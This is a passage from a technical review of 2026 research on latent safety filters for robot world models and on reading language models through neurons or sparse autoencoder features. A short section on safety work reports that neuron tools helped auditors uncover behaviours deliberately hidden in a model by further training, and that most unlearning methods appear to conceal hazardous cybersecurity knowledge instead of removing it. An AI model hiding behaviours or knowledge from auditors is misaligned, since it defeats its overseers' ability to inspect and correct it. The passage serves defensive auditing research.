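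Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest $V$ within that radius. The radius tends to grow after large errors and shrink after small ones. In the slippery zone, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle. In a test where a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the researchers fed the filters outdated camera images. Their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one.

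The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from Cao and Bansal's simulated arm and a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with 95% probability that this happens in at most 47% of the steps. This is much weaker than a guarantee of safety, which they say their method doesn't provide. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

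### Refusals of safe actions

A filter that refuses everything never accepts a dangerous action, so a bound on missed dangers has to be read together with the number of safe actions refused. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compared three latent states on this basis. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but doesn't affect the readings of the ball's position and velocity.

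All three designs use labels that record whether an action led to a collision. The first uses them to train only a classifier on top of a finished world model. The second adds them to the world model's training loss. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. The team calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| | Classifier only | Labels in the world model's loss | Separate encoder |
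|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangers from the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

A scene pair is two scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter failed to distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs. The block was in the images, but an encoder trained to predict its own next latent state can do so without recording the block. The filter still met the 2% target because the target is an average over all dangers, and most dangers came from the walls. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the third filter.

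Before training any filter, the team also measured how well each design's latent states separate safe actions from dangerous ones. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe actions that fell in the same cell as a dangerous one. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any dangerous action in the data. The share was at least 94% for the first two designs and about 45% for the third. Trained classifiers can distinguish actions within a cell, so the actual refusal rates are lower. The results come from one maze and one world model.

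### When is a world model faithful?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a formal definition. Let $F(s,a)$ be the true next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder infers when the system is in state $s$. The world model is faithful if

$$f(r(s), a) = r(F(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

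and if $r$ is injective, meaning that it never gives two different states the same latent state.

The first condition is that encoding and prediction commute. Encoding the current state and then predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the real system take a step and then encoding its new state. As with Koopman liftings, a constant encoder satisfies this condition perfectly, but requiring the encoder to be injective rules it out.

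To test the first condition, they had three well-known world models predict several steps ahead and compared the predictions with the latent states inferred from the actual images. A faithful model would score 100%. On the task of swinging up a pole attached to a cart, the model TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps when given the true state, but 30% when given images. Its controller can still solve the task, so good performance on a task is weak evidence that a model is faithful.

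A single image of a pole doesn't show its velocity, which is part of the problem. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's score from 30% to 81%. The form of the information also matters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through an invertible scrambling function, which loses no information. A second model, LeWM, still solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. So an injective map may exist even if training doesn't find a usable one.

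### Does the latent state have to keep everything?

A proof about one property doesn't need an injective representation. In the rotation example, the radius is not injective, but it was enough to prove that the point stays within distance 1. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require injectivity because they want one world model to serve any task, so their model has to be faithful, in the sense used for the chessboard, for every conclusion about the state.

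Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out what a single safety property needs. Let $h(x)$ measure the true safety of state $x$, with negative values for unsafe states, and let $\phi(z)$ be the safety value that the filter computes from the latent state. The states that share a latent state $z$ form its *fiber*. Pick one reachable reference state on each fiber, and suppose that φ never exceeds the true safety there. The *fiber defect* $D(z)$ is the most by which $h$ can drop below its reference value among the reachable states on the fiber. Then

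$$h(x) \ge \phi(z) - D(z)$$

Even if the filter keeps φ above zero in the world model, prediction errors can push φ slightly below zero in the real system. The total safety margin has to cover both this error and the largest fiber defect. Adding the margin to the filter changes the boundary it enforces, which requires verifying the filter again at the new boundary.

They illustrate this with a system of two variables in which the encoder keeps only $x_1$. The true safety value is $h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, but the filter uses $\phi = 1 - x_1$. If $x_1$ stays at 0.5, $x_2$ starts between −0.5 and 0.8, and $x_2$ changes at the rate $x_1 - a x_2$, then $\phi$ stays at 0.5 whatever $a$ is.

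- With $a = 0.8$, $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8. True safety stays at or above 0.1, and the fiber defect, measured from $x_2 = 0$, is 0.4.
- With $a = 0.4$, $x_2$ approaches 1.25 and true safety falls towards −0.125. The system becomes unsafe, but a margin of 0.625 would account for this.
- With negative $a$, $x_2$ can grow without limit, so no finite margin is enough.

In all three cases the model predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so a monitor that compares predicted and inferred latent states, like the one for the slippery car, would always show zero error. The same can happen with a pole on a cart if the encoder keeps only the pole. In two simulated runs, the latent histories were identical, but one cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

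For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a finite margin exists exactly when safety doesn't depend on any quantity that grows on its own and is unobservable from the latent state over time. This condition is much weaker than injectivity, and engineers can test it with linear algebra before they train a filter.

For learned encoders, the margins could only be estimated from samples. The experiment used 30 pairs of encoders that compress the four state variables of the cart and pole to a latent state of two numbers. One encoder in each pair was trained with an extra loss term that rewarded making the cart's position readable from the latent state. This term cut the median estimated fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated margins left room for a usable guarantee with 29 of the 30 encoders trained this way, but with none of the 29 ordinary encoders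 that kept the cart on the track. Prediction errors did not reveal this advantage, and were slightly larger on average with the extra term. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the extra term mainly improved the chance of proving that the cart would stay there.

In the maze, adding safety labels to the world model's loss had made almost no difference. Several differences between the two experiments may explain the contrast. The cart encoders received the true state, and their target was an exact position with a large weight in the loss. The maze encoder had to find a block in images, guided by yes-or-no labels with a smaller weight. Adding safety to the training loss can evidently work, but one has to check whether the trained encoder kept the relevant quantity.

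A training loss cannot make an encoder keep information that its input doesn't contain. Kim and colleagues trained a model whose only input was camera images to reconstruct infrared images of the wax as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so the model had learned that lifting helps. But the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, usually earlier than necessary, because the camera images didn't show how hot the wax was.

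### Planning with error bounds

A planner can allow for the model's errors from the start, instead of filtering another controller's actions. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) first measures the world model's one-step prediction errors on held-out data. It then uses conformal prediction to turn these errors into an ellipsoid around each prediction that should contain the true next latent state with a chosen probability. The planner searches for a path together with a rule for correcting deviations from it, and computes a tube around the path that contains every deviation the ellipsoids allow. The whole tube must stay within the part of the latent space that the data cover and that a calibrated classifier labels safe.

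The chance of leaving the tube at any point in $T$ steps stays below δ if the chance at each step is below $\delta/T$. For example, a 10% risk over 20 steps allows 0.5% per step, which takes at least 199 held-out transitions to calibrate.

In simulation, two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The planner with tubes avoided the obstacle in every trial and completed the task in 89%. Without tubes, it avoided the obstacle in 69% to 78% of trials, depending on whether it had to stay near the data. A latent safety filter avoided it in 37%. When an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, the planner with tubes stayed within the limit in 94% of trials, the versions without tubes in 25% to 31%, and the latent safety filter in none. On an easier task with a two-jointed arm, the filter did as well as the planner.

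The probability in the theorem holds only if the errors during use are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. A planner makes this assumption less plausible, because it chooses actions by optimising against the model and may favour places where the model's errors make a plan look better than it is. Nath and colleagues calibrate on randomised runs with many different starts and goals and keep the tube close to the data, which should reduce the problem.

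The theorem also concerns only the latent state. The classifier is needed to link latent states inside the tube to safe physical states, and its calibration covers images drawn at random, not those a planner selects. If a safe and an unsafe physical state share a latent state, a tube containing that latent state includes both, however small the prediction errors are.

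## Are neurons or learned features the better units for reading a language model?

In the robot experiments, researchers could test whether a latent state kept the position of a cart because they already knew that the position mattered. People who study a language model usually start without a list of the quantities that matter and have to discover them by reading the model's activations. They therefore need units that mean something individually. Two candidates are neurons and learned features, which are directions in activation space that a second network picks out. From about 2023 most researchers preferred learned features, but several studies in 2026 found neurons much easier to read than researchers had assumed.

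### One vector, many descriptions

Current language models are mostly transformers, which keep one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, feed-forward layers process each token separately, and both add their results to the stream. The neurons are in the feed-forward layers. In most recent models, neuron $i$ turns the input $x$ into the activation

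$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(a_i \cdot x)\,(b_i \cdot x)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The SiLU factor works as a gate, because it stays close to zero unless $a_i \cdot x$ is positive. The layer then adds $\sum_i h_i w_i$ to the stream. Each neuron therefore contributes one fixed vector $w_i$, scaled by its activation. When the gate is open and $b_i \cdot x$ is negative, the neuron contributes the same vector with the opposite sign.

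A list of activations doesn't have to be described neuron by neuron. If two neurons have the values 3 and 1, recording their sum and difference, 4 and 2, loses no information. In general, any invertible matrix $M$ turns the vector of activations $h$ into new variables $Mh$. If the next step multiplies $h$ by $W$, multiplying $Mh$ by $WM^{-1}$ gives the same result. All these descriptions are therefore equally good for the linear parts of the network.

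The nonlinearity distinguishes neurons from other coordinates for the same activations, because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1. They output 1 and 0, whose sum and difference are both 1. If the ReLU were applied instead to the sum and difference of the inputs, the results would be 0 and 2. Researchers call coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a *privileged basis*. The residual stream has no such coordinates, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices that could be adjusted to compensate for a rotation.

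A privileged basis gives training a reason to line concepts up with neurons. It doesn't guarantee that training does so.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Early work on image networks found many neurons that matched a recognisable concept, but also some that didn't. The best-known of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*.

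Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. If a network stored two concepts as the sum and the difference of two neurons, both neurons would respond to both concepts even though there were no more concepts than neurons, so polysemanticity alone doesn't establish the stronger hypothesis of superposition.

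Two numbers can store three concepts if each concept is assigned its own direction in a plane, with the three directions at 120° to each other. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, reading the vector along its direction gives 1, and reading it along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. But if two concepts are present at that strength, each reads as ½, and if all three are, they cancel out. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so concepts stored there can interfere with each other much less.

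If networks store concepts this way, single neurons are the wrong units, and someone has to recover the directions. In 2023 Anthropic (2023) drew this conclusion and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the job. An SAE takes a vector of activations $x$ and computes the strength $f_j$ of each feature in a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

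Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and training adjusts the directions, the matrix and the offsets $b$ and $c$. The standard version minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The squared distance penalises bad reconstructions. The other term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink this penalty by making every $f_j$ tiny and every $d_j$ long. Whoever trains the SAE chooses λ and the size of the dictionary. The loss does not measure whether the language model uses the directions, and two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

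The 2023 work found features with a single recognisable meaning in a small one-layer transformer. Anthropic (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

The SAE reconstructions left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with the output of a leading SAE usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field didn't realise this. Part of the reason may be that almost all SAE papers report the damage on a linear scale of loss (the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token), even though the same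 rise is much worse for a model whose loss is already low.

### Small circuits of neurons

Some of the case against neurons came from measuring the wrong quantity. Earlier work often compared learned features with the *outputs* of a feed-forward layer. These are vectors in the residual stream, so their coordinates have no special status. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations $h_i$ instead.

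Their test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and the question is how few units one needs to preserve this preference. They looked for a circuit, a small set of units responsible for the behaviour, in three steps:

1. Estimate each unit's contribution to the preference on 300 training pairs. The estimate is the change in the unit's activation when the subject switches between singular and plural, multiplied by the effect of a small change in that activation.
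2. Keep the units with the largest contributions.
3. On 40 new pairs, replace every other unit with its average value and see how much of the preference survives.

If $m$ is the average lead of the right verb over the wrong one, the score of a circuit $C$ in the model $M$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that all units are at their averages. A perfect circuit scores 1. Arora and colleagues call this score faithfulness, in a narrow sense, since it concerns one measured quantity. They also reversed the test by averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else, which should make the preference disappear.

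Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the layer's outputs. When Arora and colleagues estimated contributions with integrated gradients, a common method, circuits of SAE features still needed somewhat fewer units than circuits of neurons. These estimates average the effect of small changes at ten points between the two inputs, and they are often noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, and the advantage of SAE features disappeared.

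The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the attention layers are left intact. Still, 200 is a small number for a model with 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. The SAE circuits could also include an error term, which holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct and has no interpretation. Neuron circuits don't need one because neurons leave no remainder.

A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method returned 257 neurons for this question. The team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital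 of another state. In most of the team's 50 questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These interventions are good evidence that the labels match what the neurons do. Selecting 23 from 257 is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

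### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

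In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's one-layer model that year, a human rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The models, the tools, the definition of success and even the thing counted (neurons then, poles now) all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so comparing them doesn't show how much neurons have improved as units for reading a model.

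Some of the improvement may be real. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates in feed-forward layers let a model represent more concepts without making its activations less sparse. Cammarata reports a direct test on InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. After architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the network's size and training data unchanged. Neurons in smaller versions covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things either.

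Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd combinations to growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination arbitrary. Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, because no later neuron reads out that combination.

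The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though from relatively small samples. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

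*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical study behind the essay. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's feed-forward layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They defined a neuron's function by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its activations into *modes* with similar connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

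AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The team removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values simulated from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
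- Agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token well enough for the rest of the model to work with the predicted values. The 95% figure is less impressive, because a description as vague as "legal text" would separate a contract from most random passages but wouldn't distinguish a neuron for leases from one for wills.

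These percentages also need a baseline from random directions, because any direction responds most strongly to some set of texts, and people are good at finding a theme in a set of texts. Tigges and colleagues include this baseline. The case for neurons depends on the gap between neurons and random directions, which the headline figures leave out.

The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the results came from. Interpretability is supposed to help predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

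### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues also tested removing weak activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even that increase may correspond to a good deal of training, but the result shows that a minority of these neurons accounts for most of the model's performance on each token.

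inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The loss was again allowed to rise by 2.9%, and the question was how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high. The number also rose in every other family without experts:

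| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The 7.8% of neurons that Goodfire kept also excludes the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that the team left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to reach the same loss.

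In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, so each expert's neurons process only a narrow range of text. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

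A circuit of 200 neurons and a requirement of 286,000 neurons are compatible because the 200 preserve the choice between "is" and "are", while the 286,000 preserve nearly everything the model predicts about ordinary text. Neurons can give a short account of one behaviour, but nobody has a short account of a whole prediction, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

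Most descriptions of neurons identify the texts that make them fire, but a description of what a neuron contributes to the model's output can be much simpler. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatically generated description of when it fires doesn't include the name.

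Finding out what a neuron adds requires translating its output vector $w_i$ into words. This is easy for neurons in the last layers, because the model itself multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, as if all layers used the same coordinates. It works well near the end of the network and poorly near the beginning.

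*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ passes through all the later layers and changes the final residual stream. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. The lens uses its average,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

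taken over a thousand prompts, over the positions $t$ where one makes the change, and over the same and all later positions $t'$. Multiplying a vector $v$ by $J_\ell$ and then by $W_U$ gives a score for each token, and the tokens with the highest scores are the words that $v$ tends to make the model write, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged.

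The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. If a direction makes "Paris" more likely in some texts and less likely in others, the two effects can cancel. This leaves the general tendency, which a label should describe if it is meant to hold in every context.

Interventions confirm that the words have a causal role. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

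Shone and Dunlap used the lens on the output vectors of neurons, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, in that Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

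The 1% is not the share of polysemantic neurons, because the test concerns only whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron adds the same vector every time it fires with the same sign, so it does this only if that one vector contains both concepts. A neuron that fires for a hundred unrelated reasons but always adds "John" therefore passes the test, as does one that adds "John" when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative.

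Which question to ask depends on the purpose. To explain why the model wrote "John", we only need to know that this neuron pushed it towards that name. But the neuron would be a poor detector of religious text, because text about password cracking also activates it. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's modes by both what activates it and what uses its output, so they might count two modes where Shone and Dunlap find one contribution.

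The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Even in later layers, a few lens vectors never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. For example, when Claude correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, no word for "adjective" appeared in the readings, though it did appear when Claude was asked about the part of speech.

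Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their J++ lens, a newer version of the method, reduces this noise by grouping similar activations, computing a separate Jacobian for each group, and combining the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad ones. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their preliminary tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

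### What learned features still offer

Weak activations are the most obvious gap in the case for neurons. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activation range, and that descriptions are most precise there. Yet *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even neurons strongly tied to one concept respond to others. Each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. If that pattern is common, a study that looks only at the strongest activations can find one concept and miss the rest.

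Whether this matters depends on what the weak activations do. Removing them only slightly raises the average loss on ordinary text, but an average can hide a rare but important failure. (The maze filter met its overall target for accepting dangerous actions and still could not detect the block.) Learned features have weak activations too, so a fair comparison would apply the same cut-off to neurons and features. Defenders of SAEs can reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting that 90% of neuron poles are clean.

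Some concepts also need several neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) learned features that are combinations of neurons that fire together. The features for days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Someone reading the neurons one at a time could label the core "weekday" and still not know how the model distinguishes Tuesday from Wednesday. The learned combinations show this directly. Because each feature is a short list of neurons, the method also keeps the link to the individual units the nonlinearity acts on, so it can be seen as a compromise between neurons and learned features.

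The strongest argument for learned features concerns the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while the 32 feed-forward layers contain 458,752 neurons that all write to it. At most 4,096 vectors can be perpendicular to each other in that space, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap heavily even if each neuron has only one function. The stream's coordinates have no special status, so anyone who wants to know what it contains at a given point, for instance after an attention layer has copied something from an earlier token, has to find the directions that represent that information.

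Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. A recent method for splitting a model's weights into parts also yielded fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more. If Linsefors is right, the evidence for clean neurons and the evidence for superposition can both be sound, because they concern different places in the network.

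An SAE, however, describes activations as sums of directions with fixed meanings, which assumes that strength changes only the degree of a concept and that concepts add up. Labels for the output vectors of neurons also rely on the first assumption. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained vectors that violate both. One vector steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Two others each steer well for one task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated one. Because these vectors were trained to behave this way, they show what a network can do with a direction but not how often ordinary activations behave like this.

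### Neurons in safety work

A unit with a clear label can still be of little practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore compares neurons with trained tools on several safety tasks. It selects the neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Finally, they helped show that most of the tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

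Whether labelled examples are available explains much of this pattern. Someone who has examples of what they are looking for can train a classifier, which will usually be the better detector. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no examples to train on. The auditor can use neurons immediately, and can compare each one before and after further training because its position in the network doesn't change. An SAE would first need training, and it could misrepresent the behaviour the auditor is looking for. This evidence fits Arora and colleagues' modest recommendation that studies of new methods for learning features include a comparison with neurons.

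## How can one tell features of the model from artefacts of the method?

A neuron is part of the language model itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features. These features come from a second training run with its own data, loss function and random starting weights, so a feature with a convincing label may describe something the model uses, or it may be a by-product of that second run. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare against, so researchers test SAEs indirectly. They repeat the training, apply the method to untrained networks, try to refute the labels, or put the SAE's output back into the model.

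### Training the dictionary again

If a feature belongs to the model, another SAE trained on the same activations from different starting weights should also find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B using SAEs with 131,000 features, and found that different runs shared only 30% of their features.

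Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each single feature returns. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, so that the runs differed only in their starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features and could use 64 of them per token. For a feature with direction $d_i$ in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contain a similar direction:

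$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45°. That is still much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%.

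The unstable features matter less to the model. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones did, even with four times as many unstable features removed to make up for how rarely they fire. They also tend to respond to spelling and punctuation. But longer training doesn't get rid of them, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

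An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Suppose the directions for many concepts lie in one plane. One SAE may represent the plane with one set of directions and another with a rotated set, so their individual features don't match even though both found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in only about a quarter of runs.

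In GPT-2, too, the space spanned by one run's unstable features fitted other runs' unstable features almost as well as it fitted that run's own. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. The space is large, equivalent to about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size captures about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so finding the space again in another run is weaker evidence than finding a single direction again.

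The number of features that reappear depends on the type of SAE, even for the same language model. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, a hierarchical variant is trained to work with several such numbers, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
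| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |

Recurrence depends partly on the method as well as on the model. A method that ignored the activations and always returned the same list of directions would get a perfect score for recurrence.

More data also makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They required a close match in both the direction that detects a feature and the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of features matched at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already very close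 to the reference at 25 million.

When no minimum similarity was required, two thirds of the features had an agreed counterpart even at 5 million tokens, but that agreement can mean little. For example, one feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the paired features have the same position in both dictionaries, so the runs probably began from the same random weights, which would make agreement more likely.

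SAEs trained on different amounts of data provably converge to the same features as the data grow, if four conditions hold. The most demanding condition is that every dictionary that minimises the loss contains the same features. Some features remain unstable after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that this condition fails in practice or that training runs get stuck at different solutions.

### Networks that have learned nothing

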